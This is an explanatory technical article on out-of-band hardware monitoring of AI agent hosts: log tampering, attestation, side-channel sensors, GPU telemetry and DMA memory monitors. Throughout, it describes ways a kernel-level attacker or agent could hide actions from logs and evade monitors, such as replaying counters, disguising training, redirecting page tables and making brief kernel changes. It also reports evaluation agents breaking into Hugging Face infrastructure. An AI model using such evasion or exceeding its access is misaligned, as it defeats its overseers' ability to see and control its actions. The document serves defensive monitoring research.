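# Out-of-band hardware monitoring of AI agent hosts

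## Why a compromised host's logs are not enough

Out-of-band hardware monitoring of AI agent hosts means checking what a computer does while it runs an AI agent, using equipment that the computer's own software cannot alter. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, querying databases or sending messages, and other software carries them out. The monitoring equipment may be a radio receiver beside the machine, a probe on its power supply, a separate processor that reads its memory, or a tap on its network line. The monitoring is "out-of-band" because neither the measurement nor the report of it passes through software on the monitored machine.

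Security teams usually find out what a machine did by reading its logs, which are cheap and contain far more detail than any measurement of electrical current or radio noise. The case for extra hardware therefore depends on whether logs remain reliable after someone takes over the machine that writes them.

### One tool call, from request to log entry

The agent host is the computer that executes the agent's runtime and tools. The runtime is the program that sends text to the language model, reads the reply and acts on it. The model may run on the same computer or on a provider's server. Tools are mostly ordinary programs, such as a file reader, a mail client or a shell that accepts typed commands. A single use of a tool, usually lasting seconds, is called a skill. Tools run on top of the operating system. Its core, the kernel, allocates processor time and memory and carries out every access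 to disk and network.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a monitor that picks up a host's radio emissions, describes a small workflow in which an agent is meant to open a file, summarise it, write an email and send it. To open the file, the model's reply includes a request for the file tool and the file's name. The runtime reads the request and starts the tool. The tool cannot read the disk directly, so it makes a system call (a request to the kernel), and the kernel fetches the contents. The runtime then includes those contents in the next text it sends to the model.

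This step can leave two records, both on the host. One is the runtime's own log of the session. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for such logs that covers messages, tool invocations, reasoning traces and system events. The other is the operating system's audit log. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A kernel component generates an entry whenever an event matches the administrator's rules, then passes it to a background program with administrator ("root") rights. That program stores the entry in a root-owned file and sends it to a remote administrator on request.

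Now suppose an attacker has compromised the host, meaning they control its operating system at administrator or kernel level. After the summary, the attacker runs one extra shell command, which packs the file's folder into an archive and copies it to an outside server. This is workflow hijacking, the unauthorised insertion, omission, substitution or reordering of the agent's skills. The attacker also keeps the command out of both logs.

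| | Order of skills |
|---|---|
| Intended run | open file, summarise, write email, send email |
| Hijacked run | open file, summarise, **shell command**, write email, send email |
| Log of the hijacked run | open file, summarise, write email, send email |

Anyone who compares the log with the agent's instructions will find that they agree.

### Control of the kernel is control of the log

The argument that this can happen on any host runs as follows.

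1. Software on the host produces every entry in the host's logs.
2. The kernel controls that software. It generates the audit entries itself, it can rewrite the memory of the runtime and of the program that stores the entries, and it performs every write to disk.
3. An attacker, or the agent itself, can gain control of the kernel.
4. From that moment the log can contain whatever the attacker chooses, and the log alone gives a reader no way to tell a true entry from an invented one.

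Gan and colleagues call this a symmetric threat model. The monitor and the attacker are inside the same trust boundary, which encloses the components that one attacker could control together.

There is a good deal of evidence that attackers can reach the kernel. Gandhi and colleagues point to hundreds of vulnerabilities published in recent years in the Linux and Windows kernels, and they collected working code for 164 kernel exploits from public repositories. An agent that already has a shell and root rights may not need an exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated the incident in August, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) also reported it. The incident is reason enough to plan for agents that take over the machines they run on.

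It follows only that the log can be false. Attackers are often careless, and tampering can leave evidence. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a figure that forensic analysts found evidence of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated. Tampering is therefore common, but it would be odd to build a check that works only if the attacker is careless.

If the language model runs on someone else's server, its provider may keep a transcript that nobody on the host can edit. But the transcript contains only what the runtime sent, so it omits any shell command that the attacker starts directly through the operating system.

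A host's logs can be untrustworthy even without an intruder. The operator, who runs the host, has administrator control from the start, and in some settings the operator is the party under suspicion. Siddique (2026) argues in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that an outsider can trust any record only as far as they trust the party who kept it.

### Protecting entries after they are written

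Researchers have worked for years on logs that survive an attacker with root. Most of this work protects entries after they are written but does not ensure that they were true to begin with, a limit that is easy to overlook when a product promises a "tamper-proof" log.

Forward-secure logging is the neatest example. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, present a recent version called Nitro. The host and an outside auditor start with a shared secret. When the host logs its *i*-th entry, *M*ᵢ, it computes a short tag from the current key *K*ᵢ, the entry and the previous tag:

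*T*ᵢ = Sign(*K*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₁)

The logger then derives a new key from its secret state and overwrites the old key. Nobody can reverse the derivation. The auditor, who still has the starting secret, repeats the whole calculation on the entries received and checks that the final tag matches.

If the attacker gains root after entry *q*, the keys for entries 1 to *q* are already gone from the host, so the attacker cannot change one of those entries and produce a matching tag. But the attacker can take the current key, derive every later key from it, and add false entries with valid tags for as long as the machine runs. The formal definition in Zhao and colleagues allows this. Under that definition, the attacker receives the current key and state and may return any list of entries, but wins only if the list passes the check and does *not* begin with the *q* original entries. The guarantee does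 not cover later entries, and the missing shell command in the running example would have been one of them.

Other designs move the entries out of the attacker's reach, to a remote server or write-once drive. Ideally each entry arrives there before the kernel lets the logged event go ahead, but sending entries one at a time is slow. Ahmad and colleagues measured up to 78 times higher throughput for 1 MB messages than for 512-byte messages, and most log entries are smaller than 512 bytes. Audit systems therefore send entries in batches, often after collecting them for tens of seconds. An attacker can tamper with a waiting batch in a few hundred milliseconds.

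HardLog, built by Ahmad and colleagues, narrows this window by storing logs on a separate audit device. In their prototype, the device is a small single-board computer connected by USB. The host waits until all log entries so far are on the device before it executes a program or changes permissions. Entries for more routine events reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown across their test programs was 6.3%. Gandhi and colleagues replied that 15 milliseconds is still long, since a simple attack on their own machine overwrote a known memory address in about 5 milliseconds. Their design, OmniLog, delays each event until its log entry has been copied into memory guarded by a layer more privileged than the operating system. Its average slowdown was 3.2% on Arm processors and 3.6% on x86.

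In both designs, the host's own kernel still generates each log entry. In their threat models, Ahmad and colleagues disregard anything the system logs after a compromise, and Gandhi and colleagues call such entries "worthless".

Protected logs are still useful because they can preserve traces of the break-in, which help an investigator determine when the log stopped being trustworthy. But this works only if the administrator chose to log the right events. Gandhi and colleagues compared the system calls in their 164 exploits with seven sets of audit rules, drawn from security standards, a Microsoft product and academic papers. The best set covered an average of 15.4% of an exploit's system calls, and five of the seven sets each missed more than 40% of the exploits entirely. The comparison only matched lists and involved no live attacks, but it probably overstates the rules' coverage, because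 the exploits were not written to evade auditing.

Logging every system call would close the gap, but doing so with the standard Linux audit tool added up to 261% overhead in one test. Loggers also drop entries under heavy load. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, the systems they compared with Nitro lost between 31% and 98% of their data, while Nitro lost almost none. Missing entries on a busy host may therefore have nothing to do with an attacker.

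### Remote attestation and the TRACE record

Remote attestation starts from the hardware. The IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021), an early draft of what became the internet standard on the subject, describes a component called the root of trust, which supplies the device's identity and protects a store of measurements. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software. As the machine starts, it measures the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel. The root of trust signs the results, usually together with a random number from the outside party requesting them, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. That party then compares the measurements with known-good values. Many server processors can also run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates from the operating system.

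An attestation signed by a chip is stronger evidence than a log, because control of the kernel does not give an attacker the chip's signing key. But it covers only the moment of the check. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, describes an "attestation gap" in which software that passes the check at boot may later load unauthorised code, pick up a rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) or start sending data out.

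The gap is unusually wide for agents. If the agent's tools include a shell, the intended run and the hijacked run can both start from the same kernel, runtime and shell, so their boot measurements are identical. The difference is a line of text that the shell received an hour later. Spina and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that hashing works best on compiled programs and files installed in advance, and may miss scripts that software fetches or generates while it runs.

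The framework keeps measuring the running host, by default every 60 seconds. It checks a hash of the kernel's table of system calls, the list of loaded kernel modules, and the programs and network connections that processes start. These checks would catch many rootkits, but they would miss an attacker who hooks kernel functions without changing the tables, unless the system also lists active hooks. They would also miss an attacker who stays within expected behaviour. Many of the sensors run in the same kernel they are checking, so they again share its trust boundary, although the framework allows for an appraiser at a higher privilege level than that kernel. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) adds further exclusions. An attack that alters only a program's data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator, triggers no alarm, and the framework cannot detect forged measurements if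 the chip's root of trust has failed. The annex also states that nobody has yet tested the listed defences against a working implementation.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, applies attestation to agents more directly. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over the specification on 25 August 2026 from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company that developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the June preview, defines a single signed record that identifies the model, the hardware platform, the measured software, the class of data involved and the number of tool calls. The record also includes hashes of the model's weights, the policy in force and the tool-call transcript.

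The transcript comes from a gateway. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents the reference software, named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for agents' tool calls. The agent sends each call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool. The gateway runs inside a TEE. It checks each call against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it, and adds the decision to a chain of hashed entries. By default, it issues a signed record when the session ends.

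OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said in the company's announcement (OPAQUE, 2026) that people can control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". The running example tests that claim, assuming that all four skills go through the gateway. If an attacker has only tricked the model, say with instructions hidden in the file, the model requests a shell command and the gateway either blocks the request or records it as a fifth call. Software on the agent host cannot quietly remove that entry afterwards, which is an improvement on an ordinary log.

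If the attacker controls the host's kernel, the shell command runs directly and no request reaches the gateway. The record then accurately lists the other four calls, with a valid signature and the right policy hash, but omits the shell command. Fulkerson's claim holds only for what passes through the gateway. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the scope more carefully than his chief executive does. He says that a record covers the gateway boundary and that extending attestation to the tool server is still to come. AgenTrust also lists an experimental Linux sandbox for the agent, which might force calls through the gateway, but a sandbox that relies on the host's kernel fails if that kernel is compromised.

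Even the gateway's record can be trusted only under certain conditions. In software mode, which needs no special hardware, the record carries a signature but no hardware proof, and AgenTrust warns that anyone with a software signing key can reconstruct a valid-looking audit chain later. Hardware proof is also vulnerable to someone with physical access. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack that used a memory interposer costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched Intel and AMD systems. This risk may be tolerable for a company worried about intruders on the network, but it is much less so when the operator is the suspect and has the machine in its own building.

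### What a measurement from outside adds

The argument against relying on a compromised host's logs assumes that software on the host produces the evidence, so it does not apply to readings taken from outside the host. An attacker can delete the log entry for a shell command, but the processor still has to execute the command. Execution draws current, gives off radio emissions and moves data through memory, and copying the archive out sends traffic along a cable. In the example, this activity occurs when the declared work, meaning the activity that the host is supposed to perform, includes nothing like it. The receiver that Gan and colleagues use runs no code on the host and takes no data from it. A data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor on a server's network card, can read the host's memory without going through the host's operating system.

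Such equipment registers physical activity but not intent. If an attacker leaves the four skills alone and changes only the recipient of the email, the host does almost exactly the same work, and a current probe or radio receiver will very likely show nothing unusual. Gan and colleagues count this kind of parameter change as a form of workflow hijacking, but they claim only that their monitor checks whether the hardware's activity is consistent with the intended skills. It can therefore detect an attack only if the attack changes that activity. Although the host's software cannot edit the readings, an attacker with root has some influence over the activity being measured, and can adjust the processor's speed settings or shape the extra work to resemble the legitimate work.

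A reading is also of little use without a trustworthy list of what the host should have been doing, and for the reasons above that list cannot come from the host. Gan and colleagues assume a separate, trusted channel for it. A gateway outside the compromised host could provide the list, at least for tool calls. In the hijacked run, the gateway's record would show four genuine calls, while the sensor's recording would contain the activity of five skills. Whether a sensor can reliably pick out the fifth on a busy, noisy machine has to be tested, and only a few studies, most of them in 2026, have done so on AI workloads.

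## Stating the claim to check and what must be trusted

Anyone building a monitor has to choose a specific claim to check before choosing a sensor. A reading can contradict a claim such as "the host ran these four skills in this order". An electrical current trace or radio recording cannot settle whether a host is "behaving", because that question does not specify what a bad reading would look like. Once the claim is chosen, the builder has to work out who might want it to look true when it is false, and what that person could access.

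### Four claims that a reading can contradict

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examines how states could check each other's compliance, splits a similarly vague question into two tasks: checking that declared uses of computing power are as described, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. On an agent host, the verifier, who owns the sensor and judges its readings, can state a more specific claim. The table applies four possible claims to the earlier example, in which an attacker adds a shell command that packs a folder into an archive and sends it out.

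| Claim | What would differ physically if it were false | Effect of the extra shell command |
|---|---|---|
| These skills ran in this order | The sequence and length of bursts of computation, memory traffic, disk access and waiting | An additional burst between the summary and the email |
| Only declared work ran | A stretch of activity unlike any recording of declared work | Visible if packing an archive looks unlike every declared skill |
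| No more than a stated amount of computation ran | Total energy used, or the processor time and memory left over | Almost certainly too small to notice |
| No undeclared data left | The traffic on outgoing links | The archive crosses the network cable |

The sequence claim is the most informative. Gan and colleagues write the intended workflow as a list of skills, *W*, and the monitor's estimate of what actually ran as a second list, *Ŵ*. The monitor raises an alarm if

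*D*(*W*, *Ŵ*) > *δ*

where *D* is a weighted edit distance, the total cost of the insertions, deletions, substitutions and reorderings that turn one list into the other. If each change costs 1, the hijacked run is at distance 1 from the intended run, so *δ* must be below 1 to catch it. But then a single misrecognised skill in an honest run also sets off the alarm. Gan and colleagues propose to soften this by weighting changes according to how easily the monitor confuses the skills involved. They have not evaluated the full comparison at scale, and some of the attacks they list would leave the distance at zero anyway. One is tool-result poisoning, in which a legitimate tool returns corrupted output to the model.

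The declared-work claim does not specify the order of the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this claim on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work, so it flags anything that looks different. The paper describes the detector as checking whether work is declared, rather than whether it is training, the process that adjusts a model's parameters. When the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier built to recognise training stayed silent. Both were correct, because the programs were undeclared but were not training. On an agent host, a virus scan or software update would also count as undeclared unless somebody had declared it, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but not yet grounds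 for an accusation.

The compute claim is checked by accounting for chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre operator keeping a registry of its chips' activities. A verifier checks the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose an operator has 8 GPUs for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours, and the verifier has confirmed jobs that account for 5,500. The remaining 260 are too few for a hidden training run that needs 1,000 GPU-hours but enough for one that needs 200.

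Power draw can set an upper limit on how much work was done in those remaining hours, and Kimpson notes that the limit becomes much tighter once a verifier can re-run the declared work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, instead send puzzles to the GPU and time its answers. Other work on the chip delays the answers, and in their tests a language model using about 9 GB of GPU memory delayed them more than one using about 2 GB.

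A variant of the method fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and asks for a computation on it at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for something else, the answer arrives later by roughly

Δ*T* ≈ *S* / *B*

where *S* is the amount of data and *B* is the speed of the link it must cross. For 16 GB and a link that carries 32 GB per second, the delay would be half a second. Monfared and colleagues present these timings as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof.

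For the data claim, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device, not yet built, that would tap every link between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the traffic. The operator would have to keep the original data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, along with evidence that declared work produced it. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, checking *k* of them finds at least one false record with probability

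1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1% of records about 96% of the time. Those odds suit sustained cheating. A single stolen archive recorded as one entry among a million would turn up in the same 3,200 checks only about 0.3% of the time, so the verifier of an agent host would do better to check every outgoing transfer against a list of permitted ones. The design also assumes that somebody monitors the site for unlisted links. And it is aimed at the export of results, which means that hidden computation whose results stay inside would not directly contradict the claim.

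### Who might want the claim to look true

An intruder with kernel control can falsify the host's drivers, system clock and logs, but is usually remote and so cannot move an antenna or unclip a probe. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing rogue agents, assumes an adversary with similar control over the agent's virtual machine, including its kernel. It puts the policy engine and audit service in a separate virtual machine that a verifier can check by remote attestation, and it does not cover physical attacks. A sensor loses its advantage over such an adversary if it sends its readings through the host's own USB port or network connection.

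A misbehaving agent may have far less power than the intruder. If it runs without administrator rights, ordinary monitoring inside the operating system can still catch it, and costs much less than a radio receiver. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes such a monitor, which uses the Linux kernel to record the files an agent's processes touch. Its design explicitly assumes that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. *Right to History* (2026) presents a logging system with similar assumptions. It treats the agent and its tools as untrusted, but relies on its own recording software and the underlying hardware. An agent that later takes control of the kernel has all the intruder's powers, and also knows the task well enough to hide extra work among legitimate work.

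In both of those cases the verifier will often be the operator's own security team, which can install equipment and run test jobs without obstruction. An operator hiding work from an outside inspector is much harder to check, because it controls the software and the building and also writes the declaration. Kimpson's threat model lets the operator run any workload but bars it from touching the probe. The operator can still sabotage the check by secretly running training while the verifier records what declared work looks like. Kimpson found that a monitor built on such recordings can miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work, so the verifier gets no warning that the monitor has stopped working. If the operator can also reach the sensor, it could physically tamper with it.

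### What the check still trusts

Moving the measurement off the host removes the host's kernel from the list of things to trust, but the list is still long:

- The sensor has to measure what the verifier thinks it measures, and all of it. Kimpson's probe sat on the GPU's auxiliary power cable and missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the motherboard.
- The read-out path has to deliver readings unchanged. As in remote attestation, a signature from a key that the host does not hold prevents substitution, and a fresh random number in each request prevents replay.
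- The clock has to be independent of the host. If the verifier takes the start and end times of skills from the host, an attacker can stretch a legitimate skill on paper until it covers the extra burst. In the prototype that Gan and colleagues built, event data from the test machine itself marked the active interval within each recording. They say a deployed system would use an out-of-band schedule instead, but their results do not show how well that would work.
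- The analysis computer has to run the right software. Someone who replaces the classifier with one that approves everything has no need to touch the sensor.
- Calibration has to take place while the host is honest. Gan and colleagues choose radio frequencies by running processor-heavy and memory-heavy programs on the host and comparing the signal with an idle machine. An attacker who already controls the host could distort those programs and steer the verifier towards a useless frequency.
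- The record of declared work has to be true.

An operator and an inspector who distrust each other will each want to examine every item, and neither will readily accept a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust by placing a passive splitter on the line that carries hashes to the verifier. The splitter is a piece of optical fibre that divides the light and runs no software. It lets the operator read everything the verifier receives and confirm that it contains only the expected hashes, but the operator cannot interfere with the verifier's copy. This works well for hashes, which both sides can recompute. An analogue trace of current or radio noise has no single correct value to recompute, so a splitter could show the operator what the verifier received but not whether the sensor was accurate.

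### When the intended workflow may be false

Gan and colleagues assume a trusted record, which comes from the planner's task description. The planner is the part of the agent that uses the language model to turn a request into a series of skills. A secure channel carries the record to a policy store on an isolated network. This protects the record in transit, but does not help if the record was already false when it was sent.

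Suppose the planner runs on the compromised host. A user asks for a summary of a file by email, and the planner produces the usual four skills. The attacker inserts a shell command before the plan leaves the machine, so the policy store receives five skills. The host runs all five, the receiver detects them, and *D*(*W*, *Ŵ*) is zero. Every component outside the host has worked correctly, but the monitor reports the command that stole the folder as part of the plan.

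Even with an uncompromised kernel, an honest planner may add the shell command itself if the file contains hidden instructions and the planner revises its plan after reading it. One remedy is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything that an outsider could have written. That suits a nightly report that always takes the same steps, but many agents choose each skill only after seeing the result of the last. For those agents, the most anyone can specify in advance is a set of rules, such as that the agent may read files and send email but may never open a shell. The sequence claim then becomes weaker and close to the declared-work claim, with a list of permitted skills in place of an exact order.

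If the model runs on a provider's server, the provider's replies are another source of evidence, as long as the host cannot forge them on their way to the verifier. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main adversary and uses a method called Web Proofs. The host and an outside notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the provider so that neither can complete it alone, but only the host sees the text. When the exchange ends, the notary signs a commitment to all of it. The host can later reveal selected parts, which a verifier checks against the signature. The provider does not need to change anything, and the overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call.

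Such a signed transcript would expose the plan with the inserted shell command, because the provider's model never asked for one. But the host still chooses what to send. It could give the model a doctored file, receive a genuine request for a shell command, and present a valid proof of that request. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that the host may delay or suppress results, or disclose only the convenient ones. A physical sensor helps here because activity on the host without a matching transcript is suspicious. The proofs also depend on an honest notary and provider, although several independent organisations could share the notary's role.

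For the data claim, the record can consist of decisions about individual connections. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent runs in a small virtual machine, and software outside it checks every outbound connection against a list of allowed destinations or asks a person to approve it. A separate program signs the decisions. That program runs on the same physical host, which must be trusted, so the record remains reliable if the agent takes over its virtual machine but not if an intruder takes over the host.

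In an inspection, the record is the operator's declaration. The inspector does not assume it is true, and a false entry may itself breach the agreement.

### Remote models and local models

Grigor and colleagues observe that many deployed agents call a model on someone else's server and run only light coordinating software on their own host. Such a host may not need a GPU at all. Its physical activity comes from the agent's tools, which use the processor, memory, disk and network, with gaps while the host waits for the model. The sequence, declared-work and data claims are all worth checking there, but the compute claim hardly is, because an attacker can steal a file with negligible computation.

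The remote connection creates a separate problem for the data claim, because the host is supposed to send text to the provider and encryption hides that text from a network tap. An attacker could hide the contents of the archive in requests to the model that look ordinary. The tap would still measure the volume of traffic, so a verifier who also had notarised transcripts could compare that volume with the transcripts.

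When the model runs on the host, there is no provider to supply an independent transcript, and the GPU accounts for much of the machine's activity. Someone with control of the host could use the GPU to train a model or serve one to others, and the compute and declared-work claims address these uses. The model's weights, the large files of parameters that define it, are also on the machine and worth stealing. A GPU sensor can still miss the shell command from the example because the command runs on the CPU.

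### How independent the measurement is

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports a GPU's power draw, temperature, memory use and other built-in counters to any software that queries it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these counters alone reveal training. They sampled nine counters once a second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, a total of about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included ordinary training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Rahman and Tajdari fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to 30-second stretches of the data.

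In cross-validation on runs that the classifier had not seen, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the stretches that contained no training. Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them, which produced 20 families of evasion. To imitate a new trick, they left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. The average detection rate was 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp, whose own study appears below, give 98.2% as this average, but that is the cross-validation figure.)

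The hardest family of evasion methods reduced detection to 43%. The evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and spread training thinly among ordinary inference, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of added parameters. Once given examples of this method, the classifier caught every case. That is reassuring only if the verifier can obtain examples before the evader uses the method.

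All of these results assume that the counters are genuine. The counters measure physical quantities, but software delivers the readings, and Monfared and colleagues point out that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) adds that an operator could replay counters from a permitted job while running a hidden one, and no improvement to the classifier would reveal it. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that deployment against an operator would require a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier and attested monitoring software.

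How well the 98.2% figure holds therefore depends on what the adversary controls. Rahman and Tajdari also consider a cloud customer who rents a GPU but does not control the operating system beneath it. That customer can disguise a workload but cannot rewrite the readings, so the accuracy figures largely apply as reported. An agent without administrator rights is in much the same position. Against a dishonest operator or an intruder with kernel control, the figures show only how well the classifier would do if the adversary did not tamper with the counters.

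A separate processor inside the chassis, such as a DPU on the network card, is more independent because it runs its own software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes another example, a "guarantee processor" attached to an AI chip. It would issue verifiable receipts for the data the chip processed and what the chip did with that data. The host's kernel cannot simply rewrite the output of such a processor. But the processor is in the same chassis as the host, and the verifier has to trust the processor's firmware, its manufacturer and whoever has had access to the machine.

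Passive external sensors, such as radio receivers and current probes, are the most independent of the three but the least informative, since they capture the machine's activity as only one or two fluctuating signals. Baker and colleagues describe a similar trade-off: security features built into AI chips offer the most detailed view but raise severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, while external devices could be fitted to existing chips but still pose unsolved technical problems.

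Even a crude external sensor can detect activity that detailed counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their desktop machines into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's own during 49 workloads. On ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the whole machine drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. Under four of the evasion strategies, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because disguising the work kept the main processor busy, which the GPU's counters do not measure.

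## Reading memory and network traffic from separate hardware

A smart plug can show that a machine is working harder than its GPU reports, but it cannot identify the program responsible. A DPU can do so by reading the host's memory, which contains a record of every running program, but it is somewhat less independent of the host than the plug. A tap on the network cable stays outside the machine, but it records only what the host sends and receives.

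### From raw memory to a list of processes

Disks, network cards and graphics cards exchange data with a computer's main memory. Having the main processor copy every byte would be slow, so computers let these devices read and write memory themselves, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A monitor on an add-in card or a DPU uses the same mechanism to request the contents of a memory address, and the memory controller returns them without the host's kernel running any instructions.

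The monitor receives only bytes. To turn them into a list of processes (running programs), it has to find the kernel's records. In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) worked out the first three of the following steps for 32-bit Linux.

1. **Find a starting point.** Building a Linux kernel also produces a file that lists the addresses of important structures, such as the table of system calls. The monitor keeps a copy.
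2. **Convert the address.** The kernel uses virtual addresses, but the card has to request physical ones, which correspond to positions in the memory chips. For much of the 32-bit kernel, the physical address is the virtual address minus the constant C0000000 (in hexadecimal). A structure at virtual address C0300000 is therefore at physical address 00300000.
3. **Look up everything else.** Components that the kernel loads later have no fixed offset. The kernel's page tables record where each 4-kilobyte page of them is. The page tables themselves are in the region where subtraction works, so the monitor can fetch them first and then use them as the kernel would.
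4. **Follow the list.** Linux keeps a record for each process, containing its name, its number and a pointer to the next record. The monitor reads one record, follows the pointer, converts the new address and continues until it is back at the start.

The last step works only if the monitor has the correct position of each field within a record, and these positions change between kernel versions. With the wrong positions, the monitor would read part of some other field as the process's name.

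### The semantic gap

Researchers call the difference between raw bytes and a meaningful list, such as the running processes, the semantic gap. To interpret the bytes, a monitor uses the kernel's starting addresses, page tables and record layouts. Some of this information is stored in the host's memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can change what the monitor reads without tampering with the monitor itself.

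The simplest way to hide a process is to edit the pointer in the record before it so that the list skips it. The process keeps running, but a monitor that follows the list never reaches it. A monitor can instead search memory for the byte patterns that mark a process record. Spensky, Hu and Leach (2017) used both methods on Windows malware with *LO-PHI*, a system they first presented in 2016. One sample started a hidden process, named after a standard Windows service, that only the pattern search found.

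Other attacks change the address translation. The processor locates its page tables through an internal register, which a card in an expansion slot cannot read. An attacker can make a second set of page tables, point the register at them and run the kernel from altered memory, while the monitor keeps checking the original, unaltered memory. In *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks*, Moon (2017) calls defending against such attacks the most urgent work remaining on his own monitors.

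Spensky and colleagues assumed that the malware they studied would not try to defeat the reconstruction. That assumption is reasonable for sorting through thousands of ordinary samples, but much less safe on an agent host, where the attacker may know which monitor is installed and the agent may be able to look it up.

### Checking the parts of the kernel that should never change

One way to narrow the semantic gap is to check only memory that should stay the same. Copilot, the monitor built by Petroni and colleagues, was a small computer on a card in the host's PCI slot. It hashed the kernel's instructions, those of any loaded kernel modules, and the table of system calls, then rehashed them every 30 seconds and compared the results with the originals. It sent its reports over a separate cable to an administrator's machine, which could also raise an alarm if the reports stopped.

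Petroni and colleagues installed 12 publicly available rootkits on the host, and Copilot detected each of them within 30 seconds. On a web server with 90 simulated clients, checking every 30 seconds reduced throughput by 0.84%, checking every 5 seconds reduced it by 3.8%, and checking continuously reduced it by 13.5%. Throughput probably fell because the card competed with the host for memory and the PCI bus.

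Copilot did not monitor the list of processes. The kernel changes that list constantly and uses locks to stop its own components from reading a half-finished update. A card outside the kernel cannot take those locks, so it may read a partly changed record. Petroni and colleagues doubted that reading it again would help. Copilot also could not distinguish a rootkit from a legitimate driver update, so an administrator had to judge each alarm.

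In the running example, if the attacker hid the shell command by redirecting a system call, Copilot would detect the change to the table. It would not detect the attack if the attacker instead edited the log file afterwards, because every hash would still match.

### What happens between two snapshots

An attacker can also change the kernel briefly and then restore it. Suppose a change lasts *t* seconds and the monitor takes a quick snapshot every *T* seconds, at moments the attacker cannot predict. If *t* is shorter than *T*, the chance of catching the change is

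*P* = *t* / *T*

Moon built a snapshot monitor similar to Copilot and ran a rootkit that altered the system call table for a set time before repairing it. With one snapshot per second, the monitor caught about half of the changes that lasted 500 milliseconds and no more than 5% of those that lasted less than 50 milliseconds. These results fit a detection chance equal to the duration of the change divided by the time between snapshots. The same calculation applies to skills. A shell command that runs for 3 seconds has a 10% chance of appearing in a process list that the monitor reads every 30 seconds.

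More frequent snapshots help, but they slow the host. Moon's monitor reduced performance on a memory benchmark by an average of 17.5% when it took a snapshot every 50 milliseconds.

Vigilare, which Moon and colleagues first presented in 2012, observes continuously instead of taking snapshots. A circuit attached to the bus between the processor and memory copies the traffic as it passes, and sends only the writes to protected addresses to a second processor with its own memory. In Moon's tests, this design caught all of the brief changes, whatever their length, with no discernible slowdown. A later version delays each write by one clock cycle and can block it, which keeps a clean copy of the kernel in main memory.

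These results come from small embedded systems, one with 64 MB of memory. The researchers could add circuits to the chip design, which a server's owner cannot do. In current server processors, the memory controller is on the processor chip, so there is no exposed bus of this kind to attach a circuit to.

Bus snooping also misses some changes. Processors keep recently changed data in a cache and write it to memory later, so a rootkit can add itself to the kernel's list of modules and remove itself before either change reaches the bus. The basic Vigilare design also protects only regions that should never change. Eight of the ten Linux rootkits that Moon lists altered at least one such region, but the other two changed only data that the kernel rewrites in normal operation.

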